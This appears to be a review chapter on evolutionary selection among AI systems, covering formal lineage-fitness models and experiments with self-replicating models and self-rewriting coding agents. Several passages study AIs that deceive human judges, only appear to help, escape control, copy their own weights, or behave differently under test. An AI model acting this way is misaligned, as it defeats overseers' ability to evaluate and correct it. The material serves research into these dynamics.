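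Growth and survival, however, can only sort what already exists. Building a new trait requires producing variants of the survivors and keeping the better ones. This doesn't require a population in the ordinary sense. A developer can change one part of a service, test it, keep the change if the score improves or undo it if not, and then repeat. Improvements accumulate even though there are never more than two versions to compare. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses definitions that fit this case. It defines a generation as a cycle of improving a model or agent, and the configuration as what is inherited. It classes selection among existing variants as Darwinian evolution, and a learned improvement that later systems inherit as Lamarckian.

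If selection doesn't require reproduction, longevity has to be weighed against descendants. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that nobody dares to switch it off. The entangled one lasts longer. But if developers base all their new systems on the other, the entangled one leaves no descendants, like the DNA in the hen's wing. Which of the two is fitter then depends on whether we count years of operation or influence on later models.

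The table lists the six main candidates. Some entries describe copying that already happens routinely, and others describe rarer kinds, such as an agent copying its own weights. A model family or a company usually grows without producing another, so for these two the table lists the parts that are passed on.

| Candidate | What is copied | Who copies it | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of learned numbers, or a detachable part such as an adapter | Company engineers, people who download published weights, and sometimes an agent acting without permission | The numbers themselves, after further training or merging |
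| Model families | The base model's weights, carried into each derived model | Developers who fine-tune or merge members of the family | The choice of base model, and the number and kinds of models derived from it |
| Agent instances | Often nothing; otherwise notes, settings or code that another instance takes up | Operators who start new instances, and other agents | Instructions, memory and tools |
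| Prompts and personas | The text of an instruction, or a manner that a later conversation or model reproduces | Users, developers, programs that search for better prompts, and models that imitate | Wording, tone and character |
| Companies | Designs, working practices and strategies; seldom the whole firm | Managers, staff who change employers, and competitors | Products, methods, and willingness to delegate decisions to AI |
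| Ideas in training data | Claims, styles and habits found in text | People and models that write or repeat them, and developers who collect the text | Content, phrasing and how often an idea appears |

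## Mathematical models of AI lineages and their measures of fitness

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's paper had no model. In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked how secure a model Hendrycks would need before publicly putting the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen wanted any such model to assume that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, as they already had in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also wanted it to assume that people can offer AIs contracts that tie rewards to results, as they do with employees. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants.

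Several models appeared in 2026. To write one, a modeller has to specify exactly what multiplies and what counts as success, both of which a verbal argument can leave open.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris starts from a standard model in biology, in which each genotype has a fixed fitness and mutates into other genotypes with fixed probabilities. Even in this model, the fittest genotype doesn't always win. Suppose fitness is a bell curve over a single trait, and mutation spreads offspring around their parents in another bell curve. By Harris's formula, a fitness peak of height 10 that is as wide as the mutation curve supports growth by a factor of about 6.2 per generation. A peak of height 8 that is three times as wide supports about 6.8. The lower peak wins because mutations reduce fitness less on a wider peak. Experiments with viruses support this result.

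Mutations in DNA are small and roughly reversible, so a population with finitely many genotypes can settle into a stable mix. Harris does not expect this of AIs that design their successors, because a successor may have little in common with its parent and will almost never be a program that existed before. He therefore arranges all possible programs in an infinite tree, where each program has one parent and can appear in only one generation.

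Two quantities drive the model. The first, $Q_{mn}$, is the probability that program $n$ designs program $m$ as its successor. People don't control it, because a program does whatever its code makes it do. The second, $f_n$, is the fitness of program $n$, meaning the computing power that people allot to its descendants. They might base this on how well the program does other jobs, or on their own impressions from talking to it and testing what it designs. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, then

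$$y_m(t+1)=\sum_n Q_{mn}\,f_n\,y_n(t)$$

For example, if there are 10 units of a program with fitness 3, and it designs program $m$ 20% of the time, it adds 10 × 3 × 0.2 = 6 units of $m$ to the next generation.

This partly meets Cowen's first request, since $f$ can include anything that pleases people. But Harris takes $f$ as given rather than deriving it from anyone's choices, and his model has no contracts.

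### The lineage exponent

A program's own fitness covers only one generation. To look further ahead, Harris starts with one unit of program $n$ and adds up all its descendants after $s$ generations, a total he calls $Z_n(s)$. In each generation, the total is multiplied by the average fitness of the descendants then running, $\langle f\rangle_n$. The lineage exponent is the growth factor per generation that results in the long run:

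$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}=\lim_{s\to\infty}\Big(\langle f(0)\rangle_n\,\langle f(1)\rangle_n\cdots\langle f(s-1)\rangle_n\Big)^{1/s}$$

It uses the ordinary average over programs within a generation and the geometric mean across generations.

Suppose lineage A has a fitness of 3 in its first generation and 1.5 in every later generation, while lineage B always has a fitness of 2. The two lineages start at the same size.

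| Generations elapsed | Size of A | Size of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 53% |
| 3 | 6.75 | 8 | 46% |
| 10 | 115 | 1,024 | 10% |

A company that compared A and B after one generation would conclude that A was winning, and it would be right as measured by computing share. But A's early success matters less as generations pass. A's geometric mean fitness is 1.61 over ten generations and 1.51 over a hundred, and its lineage exponent is 1.5, compared with 2 for B.

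Harris's takeover criterion generalises this example. If programs with some trait have a higher long-run growth factor than programs without it, their share of the population approaches 100%. The exact condition is that the lowest long-run value for the group with the trait exceeds the highest for the group without it, because a group's growth factor may never settle on one value. For example, a lineage could alternate between stretches of fitness 1 and fitness 2, each so much longer than the last that the lineage's running average never stops rising and falling.

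Two lineages with equal exponents can still have different long-run shares of the population. For example, if one lineage always has a fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of $t/(t+1)$ in generation $t$, both have an exponent of 1, but the second shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ and its share goes to zero.

The exponent can only stay the same or fall along any line of descent, because an ancestor's lineage includes those of its descendants. When every exponent exists, the share of any branch with a lower exponent than the original program must eventually vanish, however many descendants the branch has in the meantime.

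Nobody can measure the lineage exponent, because it is a limit that no finite record determines. Two surviving lineages with identical histories for a thousand generations could still have different exponents. The exponent helps in working out what would follow from assumptions about the future, but a developer choosing between two models would have to use another measure.

### When fitness falls and when it rises

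Harris shows that average fitness can fall to zero even if people keep giving more computing power to fitter programs. People can only choose among the programs that earlier programs have designed, and those may all be getting worse. Suppose every program is equally likely to design a successor 90% as fit as itself or one 60% as fit. Even if people favour the fitter successors each time, the best program after 20 generations has only about 12% of the original fitness. In the Price equation, the loss of fitness between parent and successor outweighs the gain from selection.

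One remedy is for every program to have at least some fixed probability, $\eta$, of designing a successor no less fit than itself. The long-run geometric mean of average fitness then can't fall below $\eta$ times the highest fitness that programs can reach. With $\eta$ at 0.1 and a maximum fitness of 10, this lower bound is only 1, and average fitness could keep fluctuating above and below it.

Harris gets a much stronger result from a condition he calls locking, under which each program has at least a fixed probability of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit.

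A numerical example illustrates the proof. If the limit is 10 and the probability of locking is 10%, one group consists of all locked copies with a fitness above 9.5. Its members produce only copies of themselves, so their descendants stay in the group. The population outside the group grows by a factor of at most 9.5 per generation. Each program with a fitness of 9.5 or less adds at most 9.5 programs to that population. If a program outside the group is fitter than that, at least a tenth of its offspring enter the group, so it adds at most 10 × 0.9 = 9 to the population outside. Since 10 is the limit of what programs can reach, a program with a fitness of, say, 9.8 eventually appears. Its locked copies multiply by 9.8 in every generation and outgrow everything outside the group. The same argument works for a threshold of 9.9 or 9.99, so average fitness must approach 10.

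Harris also proves that locked copies come to make up almost the whole population, so almost nothing in it is still designing anything new. The guarantee requires locked copies to keep their fitness indefinitely, but people may become less willing to run a program as their needs change, even if the program stays the same.

The upper limit also matters because, without one, each record-breaking program can have enough offspring to outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those offspring are useless. In Harris's construction, if 10% of the offspring are locked and 5% break the next record, nearly 85% of the population can have zero fitness while average fitness grows without bound. High average fitness can therefore be a poor guide to the fitness of a typical program.

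### Fitness awarded by human judgement

Programs can please people without being useful to them, so Harris models fitness as the sum of two parts, one earned by real capability and the other by deceiving whoever does the judging. He assumes that programs pass on the two parts separately and that any level of one can occur with any level of the other. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection then drives both parts to their maximum, even if deception contributes much less than capability. For example, if capability can contribute up to 8 and deception up to 2, a program can reach a total of 10 only with 8 from capability and 2 from deception.

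He provisionally concludes that people should use objective, automated tests to allot computing power. AIs might still learn to score well without doing what the tests were meant to measure, but they would gain no special advantage by misleading a human judge.

The result depends heavily on treating capability and deception as independent. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, or if judges caught some deceivers and cut their allocation, the two maxima might not be compatible.

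In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who work on financial engineering at MIT, quantify a trade-off of this kind. They consider AIs that can respond to human control in four ways. A self-directed AI puts all its resources into replicating. A compliant one helps people and grows 10% less as a result. The third only appears to help and grows 15% less, and the fourth escapes human control and grows 20% less. People penalise AIs they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge 10% of the self-directed and compliant ones.

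Compliant AIs grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an AI's growth. With a weaker penalty, self-directed AIs grow fastest. With a stronger one, AIs that only appear to help do best, because they always avoid the penalty while compliant ones are sometimes penalized by mistake. At a penalty of 90%, for example, compliant AIs keep 82% of their potential growth and those that only appear to help keep 85%. Harsher punishment can therefore make a population less honest unless the judging also improves.

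The same paper comes closest to Cowen's second request. Suppose helping costs an AI a fraction $c$ of its output, and people pay a reward worth a fraction $B$. Helpful AIs get it with probability $s$, and unhelpful ones with probability $1-s$. Selection favours AIs that always help if $s$ is above one half and

$$(2s-1)\,B\ge c$$

If helping lowers an AI's fitness by 10% and people reward the right AIs 80% of the time, the reward has to raise fitness by at least 17%. If people do no better than chance, no reward is large enough. This model is simpler than a real contract because the AIs don't bargain or reason about the terms. But it qualifies Cowen's optimism. An AI that makes everyone better off gains nothing over its competitors if people treat all AIs alike, so people have to both want helpful AIs and be able to tell which ones helped.

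### Copies that share their luck

Harris gives every program a definite fitness and so leaves out bad luck that affects a whole lineage at once. Copies of one model share the same weights and often the same data centres, so they can easily fail together. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that such shared failures can reverse the ranking of two policies.

In their example, an agent must either finish its task or obey a rule of conduct. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%, and all copies in a generation face the same environment. Copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others leave no descendants. A single copy is most likely to reproduce if it always finishes the task, but if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards obedience. The lineage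 with the highest long-run growth has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule, even though its copies then make the rewarded choice only 68% of the time on average.

Ranking the lineages by expected size gives the wrong answer here. Suppose each successful copy leaves two. After ten generations, the expected size of the lineage that always finishes the task is about 110 per founder, against 22 for the mixed one. But the 110 comes from an 11% chance of having 1,024 copies and an 89% chance of having none. The same problem arises in Sober's example of a population that grows in nine years out of ten and is still virtually certain to die out. The result depends on the copies sharing the same luck. If each copy faced an independent 80% chance, always finishing the task would be better for the lineage as well.

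In the other November paper, Lo and Zhao define an individual AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of some reference model. A larger model counts as several instances, so population size measures computing power rather than the number of models running. Ten copies of a model 20 times the size of the reference model count as 200 instances, twice as many as a hundred copies of the reference model. A lineage, such as a model family or the products of one training recipe, consists of all the instances that share a heritable policy. Two models could therefore belong to the same lineage even if each was trained separately from scratch, with no weights copied between them.

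If individuals are defined this way, it matters whether they act separately. Suppose that in each generation there is a 5% chance that a whole lineage fails, that people then restart only the AIs that were helping them, and that helping reduces an AI's growth in normal times by 10%. Lo and Zhao's formula implies that a lineage grows fastest when half its instances help. Helping insures the lineage against failure, but too much of it slows growth in normal times. If AIs can also restart themselves, with 30% of the capacity that people have for restarting them, the best proportion of helpers falls to about 21%.

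Now suppose that all the instances in a lineage make a single choice together. The lineage can no longer hedge, because either every instance helps or none does. The costs and risks are the same as before, and only the number of instances that choose together has changed.

The paper warns that its thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. For example, nobody has good figures for how often an entire lineage of AIs fails.

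### Selection, learning and search

These results mostly concern where a population ends up. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by the same two researchers, compares how quickly three kinds of evolution get there. The environment changes once, and the best policy goes from choosing a certain action 40% of the time to choosing it 60% of the time. At that moment, only one individual in 10,000 follows the new policy.

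The measure of success is growth regret, the expected logarithm of growth that a population loses by not behaving in the best way. If the best probability is $p$ and the population uses $f$, the regret is

$$R_p(f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$, this equals 0.081, so the adapted lineage typically gains about 8% on the other each generation.

Under Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as one displaces the other. At 8% a generation, the adapted lineage needs about 114 generations to equal the other in size. In simulations, regret took 145 generations on average to fall to 1% of its starting value. Under Lamarckian evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on what it has learned. Its behaviour moves from 40% to 42%, then to 43.8%,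 and regret falls to 1% of its starting value in 22 generations.

Under agent-directed evolution, an AI also drafts one or more variants of itself in each generation before it learns. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. With one variant, behaviour moves from 40% to 46.5% on average in the first generation. Regret falls to 1% in 6.2 generations with one variant and in 3.9 with ten.

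This ranking depends on how fast the systems learn. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, which is longer than selection takes by itself. Slow learning reduces the adapted lineage's advantage, which weakens selection before the learners have caught up.

In this model, retention means that an outside evaluator compares the variants and keeps the one closest to the best behaviour. The paper matches evaluation and retention in AI with differential reproductive success in biology. Hendrycks used "retention" to mean heredity, the resemblance between later agents and earlier ones. Two writers can therefore agree that AI systems show retention but be referring to different conditions of Lewontin's.

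How much of the speed comes from selection is also debatable. When an AI drafts a single variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the improvement from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction. Choosing among ten variants saves only another 2.3 generations. In the Price equation, the evaluator's choice counts as selection if the units are variants, but belongs in the copying term, together with learning, if the units are lineages.

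The assumption about direction matters most when the evaluator is wrong. Suppose the evaluator selects for 55% when the best behaviour is 60%. The AI settles at 55%, and drafting more variants only speeds this up. Natural selection can still correct the error, since a lineage that behaves correctly keeps growing slightly faster. But its advantage is now only about 0.5% per generation, so starting from one in 10,000 it would need about 1,800 generations to become as common as the rest.

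Because the model has no mutation, even this slow correction requires that some lineage already has the right behaviour. It also requires that real results decide which lineage grows. If a company uses the same faulty score both to choose variants and to hand out computing power, nothing corrects the error. The model also holds the speed of learning and the quality of search constant, so it leaves out what makes self-improvement most worrying, the possibility that AIs get better at improving themselves.

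### Selection between and within companies

None of these models includes companies as a separate level, although companies decide which AIs to run. The Price equation can include them if each company counts as a "parent", as *The Price equation program* shows for groups of individuals. A company's trait value is then the share of its copies that have some trait, and its fitness is the factor by which its number of copies grows. The covariance term becomes the change caused by differences in growth between companies, and is positive if companies where the trait is more common grow faster. The copying term becomes the change within companies, including any selection among their models.

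Suppose two companies each run two variants of a model, an engaging one that tries to keep users talking and a restrained one. In Company 1, the number of engaging copies is multiplied by 1.2 over a year and the number of restrained copies by 1.0. In Company 2, which is growing much faster, the factors are 2.2 and 2.0.

| | Engaging copies | Restrained copies | Engaging share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 80 → 96 | 20 → 20 | 80% → 82.8% |
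| Company 2 | 20 → 44 | 80 → 160 | 20% → 21.6% |
| Both | 100 → 140 | 100 → 180 | 50% → 43.75% |

Like the flattering agents in the earlier example, the engaging variant increases its share within both companies but loses share overall. Company 1 grows by a factor of 1.16 and Company 2 by 2.04, for an average of 1.6. The covariance between a company's growth and its engaging share is −0.132, which gives −0.0825 when divided by 1.6. The term for change within companies is +0.02. The two terms add up to −0.0625, the drop in the variant's overall share from 50% to 43.75%.

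Biologists usually see this pattern when studying altruism. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* describes simulated colonies in which selection within colonies tends to disfavor altruists, so altruism can spread only if selection among colonies makes up for the loss. The restrained variant here is in a similar position.

If the rates stay the same for longer, the engaging share falls to about 32% in the fifth year, then recovers and passes 50% in the fifteenth. By then almost all copies belong to Company 2, where the engaging variant still grows by a factor of 2.2 a year and the other variant by 2.0. These are also the two variants' long-run growth factors across the whole market, so Harris's takeover criterion correctly predicts the final outcome from the start. It does not show that the engaging variant will spend more than a decade in the minority first.

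The two terms of the Price equation don't show what caused the change. Suppose the company makes no difference, so that engaging copies multiply by 1.2 and restrained copies by 1.0 in every company. Company 1 still grows faster because it has more engaging copies, and the equation puts +0.016 in the term for change between companies. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, avoids the Price equation for this reason. It uses contextual analysis, which regresses each individual's fitness on its own trait and the average trait in its group. Contextual analysis of these figures correctly finds that the company has no effect.

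In the original example it does find one, because copies of each variant multiply less in the company with more engaging copies. But with only two companies, we can't tell whether engagement drove customers away or Company 2 had some unrelated advantage, such as lower prices.

*Beyond formal equivalence* argues that the meaning of the terms depends on the process that produced the figures and can't be inferred from the algebra. *Price's equation made clear* takes a less strict position on a related dispute, treating explanations by group and by kinship as two ways of describing the same process. That may be enough to describe what happened, but a regulator deciding whether to change how companies compete or how they train their models needs to know whether competition or training caused it.

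### Where one lineage ends and another begins

Lineages in these models compete without exchanging anything. The two lineages in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* never learn from each other, so the well-adapted one can spread only by outgrowing the other. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their main model leaves out coordination among instances, as well as selection through the organisations that build and deploy AI. Harris lists more omissions: communication between AIs, alliances, strategic competition between lineages, and any response by AIs to what people do. His tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing part of an earlier one.

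The most serious omission for the idea of a lineage is communication. On the tree, every program except the first has exactly one parent, so two programs' sets of descendants either don't overlap or one lies inside the other, and it is always clear which descendants to count. Real AI systems already break the one-parent rule. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* reports that the roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 shared intermediate findings and built on one another's results. Models can also pass on traits through training data.

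If programs can learn from one another, what a program designs depends on which others are running at the time. The probabilities in $Q$ then change with the mix of programs, and the lineage exponent is no longer a fixed property of a program. The same program could found a lineage that grows if there are useful programs to learn from, but shrinks if it runs alone.

Measuring a lineage's share of the population also becomes harder when programs can adopt traits from programs other than their ancestors. Suppose program A discovers a better way of designing successors, and the descendants of program B read about it and adopt it. People then retire A and all its copies. On Harris's tree, A's lineage is extinct and its exponent is zero, but every program still running uses A's method. If a lineage includes every program that inherits traits from its founder by any route, those programs belong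 to both A's and B's lineages. Each lineage then has 100% of the population, so their shares no longer show which was more successful.

One way around this is to track the trait, here A's method, instead of the program. Harris's mathematics already allows a trait to gain members from outside, when a program without the trait designs one that has it. The takeover criterion would still hold mathematically, since it only compares how fast two groups grow. But a trait that spreads by communication grows through adoption by existing programs as well as through offspring, and the number of new adopters depends on how many programs still lack the trait. A method could therefore spread very quickly while every program that used it from the start was dying out.

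## Experiments that evolve models, programs and agents

An experimenter has to build a system that makes copies, decide which parts can vary, and write the rule for which variants become parents, whereas a theorist can simply stipulate what multiplies and what counts as success. The experimenter's decisions can determine much of the outcome in advance, so the informative results are mostly the ones they don't determine.

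### Development within a training run, selection between models

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva argues that selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages, as people copy, modify, deploy or abandon finished models or distil them into successors. He calls the training of a single model development, more like an embryo's growth than the evolution of a species. During training, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in many small steps to reduce its prediction errors. Mallen and Shlegeris instead describe this process as selection among cognitive patterns.

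In the Price equation, the choice of unit affects how much of a model's learning counts as selection. If the units are models, a training run contains only one, so fitness doesn't vary and the covariance term is zero. Everything the model learns then goes into the copying term. If the units are cognitive patterns, some of that learning counts as selection.

The trait he follows is which situations a model can tell apart. For example, a model that has never seen a bracket can't distinguish balanced brackets from unbalanced ones. He gives four conditions under which models form a Darwinian population:

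1. Descendant models inherit a good deal from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or data.
2. Inherited modifications make lineages differ in what they can tell apart.
3. The better a lineage is likely to do in deployment, the more likely people are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
4. Success in deployment depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

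The first three conditions are Lewontin's, applied in a new setting, and the fourth makes the whole model the interactor. Predicting where the population will go takes stronger assumptions. Each lineage's model must stay fixed while people evaluate it, and its chance of becoming a parent must be proportional to its fitness. Fitness must depend only on the model's own performance, and mutations only on the current model, not its history. If all this holds, selection will on average favour models that make the distinctions their tasks require, but only as far as the available mutations allow.

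Dalla Riva thinks some departures from these assumptions do little harm. Boudry and Friederich count borrowing between companies and deliberate engineering against the idea that AI evolves, but he thinks both can simply speed up the search for the same target. He considers departures serious when they change the target, as when tasks shift quickly, engineering alters what developers are effectively optimising, or fitness depends heavily on which other models are around.

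He acknowledges that the conditions are more plausible in his populations of tiny models than in commercial markets, and he doesn't claim that today's AI industry meets them. The industry would not meet them if, for example, a model gained customers because a rival had an outage or because its maker bundled it with office software, rather than because it performed well.

### When training and selection reward different things

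Dalla Riva also separates what training rewards from what decides whether a lineage is kept. A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. He calls the demands of this task the token ecology. People then decide which lineages to keep based on benchmarks, results in deployment and users' preferences, and he calls these demands the evaluation ecology. The two overlap, but each can reward distinctions that the other ignores. Whether a proof is valid may barely affect which word comes next, yet it matters a great deal on a mathematics benchmark. Fine details of spelling may help with prediction and make no difference to any benchmark.

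A model can therefore be ideal by the standard of its training and still belong to a lineage that people abandon. Developers can narrow the gap by mixing tasks that resemble the evaluation into later training. Suppose the original training separates two situations with strength $s_0$, the new tasks separate them with strength $s_1$, and the model needs a strength above $\varepsilon$ to tell them apart. The new tasks must then make up more than this share of the mixture:

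$$\alpha^*=\frac{\varepsilon-s_0}{s_1-s_0}$$

With $s_0 = 0.01$, $s_1 = 0.41$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the threshold is 10%.

Dalla Riva tested the idea on tiny language models trained on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The trait that varied was a number in the training recipe, the share of the training code that contained brackets. At zero, the model was trained on the same code with the brackets removed. The training data never labelled code as balanced or unbalanced. The evaluation measured how much better a model predicted real code than code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets scored −0.002, meaning they predicted both about equally well. A bracket share of 10% raised the score to 0.46, and 100% raised it to 0.78.

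He then let a population of recipes evolve, using each recipe's evaluation score as its fitness. Over 25 generations, the average share of bracket-rich data rose from 0.47 to 0.89. The rise was noisy, but in nearly every generation the selected parents' average was at least as high as the whole population's. The difference between those two averages is the selection term of the Price equation.

The direction of this result was almost guaranteed, because scores rose steadily with the bracket share and the score was the fitness. The more interesting finding is that the models learned a structural property of code without labels. In a companion experiment, the added training data included a token stating whether the brackets balanced, and selection raised the average share of such data from 0.46 to 0.92. That version is weaker evidence because the training data explicitly labelled the property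 being tested. Dalla Riva also warns that selection may not favour more test-like training if that training teaches models to game the evaluation or damages their other abilities.

His experiment only partly fits his own account of the units of selection. The models were the interactors because they took the test, but he measured the spread of a trait that belonged to the recipe. This is closer to Lo and Zhao's definition of a lineage, which doesn't require shared weights.

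### Language models with a genome of text

Hintze (2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*) built a system in which the inherited material is text. Exact copies of a weights file would not vary, so his models reproduce by writing out a program, which he calls the genome. The surrounding software runs this program, which builds a new model and trains it on the program's own text. The software then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out the genome again. Any errors it makes are mutations. The weights last for one generation and are not copied, so in this system they are part of the body rather than the genome.

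The first version copied itself well but could hardly vary. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was lethal because it broke the code. Hintze then added comments, which the program ignores. A mutation in one of these comments established heredity. It changed "ever" to "evs." and passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, then to all 20 offspring of one of those.

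For selection to work, Hintze needed mutations that would change a model gradually. He wrote a deliberately poor replicator whose settings, such as model size and learning rate, were each the sum of several short lines of text. Every generation had 100 organisms, each with 40 units of computing. An organism first used units for its own training, then produced one offspring with each remaining unit. A random draw from all the offspring filled the next generation.

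Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, after a bottleneck in which only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms worked. Two mutations caused the increase. The first made training use more resources, so its carrier could produce only 21 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 24. But 12 of the mutant's offspring were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's. The mutant would have ranked below its ancestor by number of offspring, although its descendants took over the population.

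An earlier run used a poor measure of fitness. Hintze had chosen parents by how little training they needed, as a measure of replication speed. A mutant that barely trained at all was the fittest by this measure, and it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

Selection also preserved only what the measure covered. Hintze followed three single lineages, keeping the fittest child at each step in two of them and a high-scoring child that could reproduce in the third:

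- One lineage carried a short story, and its fitness combined copying accuracy with low cost. It cut the cost of a copy more than 20,000-fold, while the story lost words and drifted away from its original meaning.
- Another carried 100 facts, which had no effect on fitness. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 of the questions.
- The third carried a controller for a simple game of catching blocks, and its fitness was its score in the game. It played perfectly by step 107, but a mutation early on had doubled the cost of a copy, which selection ignored.

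The third lineage progressed partly because Hintze had built in a mechanism that varied the controller's 64 letters and left the rest of the genome mostly unchanged.

In another experiment Hintze reversed the roles. Offspring inherited the weights, and the text those weights produced was a program that copied them with small random changes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The controllers started with 50% of trials correct and improved to only 57–60% on average. Accumulated mutations broke the copying program, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve others stopped evolving because an error turned the mutation instruction into a comment. Their copies were then exact, which protected them from lethal mutations but left no variation for selection to act on. To prevent this, Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact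 copies had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

Weights can be the genome in one system and part of the body in another, depending on how copying works. A single act of reproduction can also transmit different traits with very different accuracy. When Hintze had a small commercial-style language model teach a child model by distillation, the child learned to copy the genome almost exactly. But after two billion tokens of training, its benchmark scores exceeded chance by only about a third as much as its parent's did.

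Hintze's software supplied the computing, trained the models and fixed how randomly they wrote, and a large language model wrote the ancestral genomes. He compares this support to what a host cell provides for a virus. The experiments show that language models can evolve with this support, but leave open whether anything similar could arise without it.

### Evolved copying compared with built-in copying

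Hintze began with a working replicator, whereas Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with 524,288 random programs. Each program was 32 bytes of machine code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The experimenters divided the programs into 32 groups, called niches, and gave each niche a polynomial to compute, such as $n^2+n$.

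When two programs meet, the simulator joins their code, runs it and splits the result back into two programs. One replaces the other only if the code itself does the copying. Computing the polynomial correctly raises a program's chance of completing a meeting from 30% to as much as 100%, minus a penalty for running time. Success at the task therefore only gives a program more opportunities to copy itself. If a program calculates perfectly but can't copy itself, another program will eventually overwrite it.

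Replication and calculation both emerged from the random code. The earliest successful replicators needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. As they spread, they crowded out the programs that could calculate, and the number of solved tasks fell. A more compact kind later displaced them. It used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free for arithmetic. It also survived mutations better, so it took over even when there were no tasks, though it took over sooner when there were.

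For comparison, Cicala and colleagues ran a version with built-in copying, in which the simulator itself overwrote one program with an exact copy of the other. Both versions solved the linear tasks in most runs, but built-in copying did better on harder ones:

| Type of task | Runs solved with evolved copying | Runs solved with built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
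| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

The genealogies also differed: programs that solved a given task usually traced back to the same niche across runs when copying was built in, but to several niches when copying evolved. Extra mutation doesn't explain this, since evolved copying gave broader genealogies at every mutation rate tested. However, the genealogy labels record only the last solved niche from which a lineage received material. The code that solved the task may have come from elsewhere, so the genealogies show how replicating programs moved between niches, not where solutions originated.

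Built-in copying resembles human-controlled selection, in which people make the copies, while evolved copying is closer to uncontrolled selection. In the soup, programs with built-in copying were better at the assigned tasks, and programs that evolved copying reached their solutions by more varied routes. The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to modern AI, because a copying routine is a large burden for a 32-byte program, but an agent that can already use a computer needs very little extra to copy a file.

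The experimenters still shaped both versions through the tasks, the odds of meeting and the layout of the niches. The layout was especially important, because isolated niches solved only linear tasks. When 5% of pairings could draw on the whole population, solutions to easy problems could serve as starting points for harder ones.

The penalty for running time applied only while a program's arithmetic was being tested. As a side effect, programs in a minority of runs evolved to behave differently during tests than in meetings. Their behaviour depended on a memory register that was always zero in meetings but usually held another number during tests. Some skipped copying themselves during tests, when it would only have added to their running time. The behaviour was harmless, but selection had produced it in programs with no understanding of what a test is.

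### Agents that rewrite their own code

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a simple program wrapped around a language model. The agent produces a child by studying records of its own tests, proposing a new feature and adding it to its code. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents.

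Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, and that chance rises with its own benchmark score and falls with the number of children it already has. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, and when each new agent had to build on the latest one.

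Here the agent's code evolves, including its tools, instructions and ways of working, while the language model's weights stay frozen. In the Polyglot experiment, agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite their code and o3-mini to take the test, so the same code reproduced with one set of weights and faced selection with another.

The number of children an agent has mostly reflects the rule for choosing parents, which Zhang and colleagues wrote and the agents can't alter. Because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coding score is a sign that an agent will also be better at improving itself. The rule rests on this assumption, which the experiment doesn't test separately.

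### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption by comparing an agent's own score with the success of its descendants. They found that a high-scoring agent's descendants may fail to improve, and that a weaker agent may produce a better lineage. In terms of the Price equation, a high score can get an agent selected, but its children's traits also depend on the changes it makes when it copies itself.

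Their measure is based on the clade, which is an agent together with all its descendants. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected performance of the best member of its clade when the computing budget runs out:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\mathrm{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right]$$

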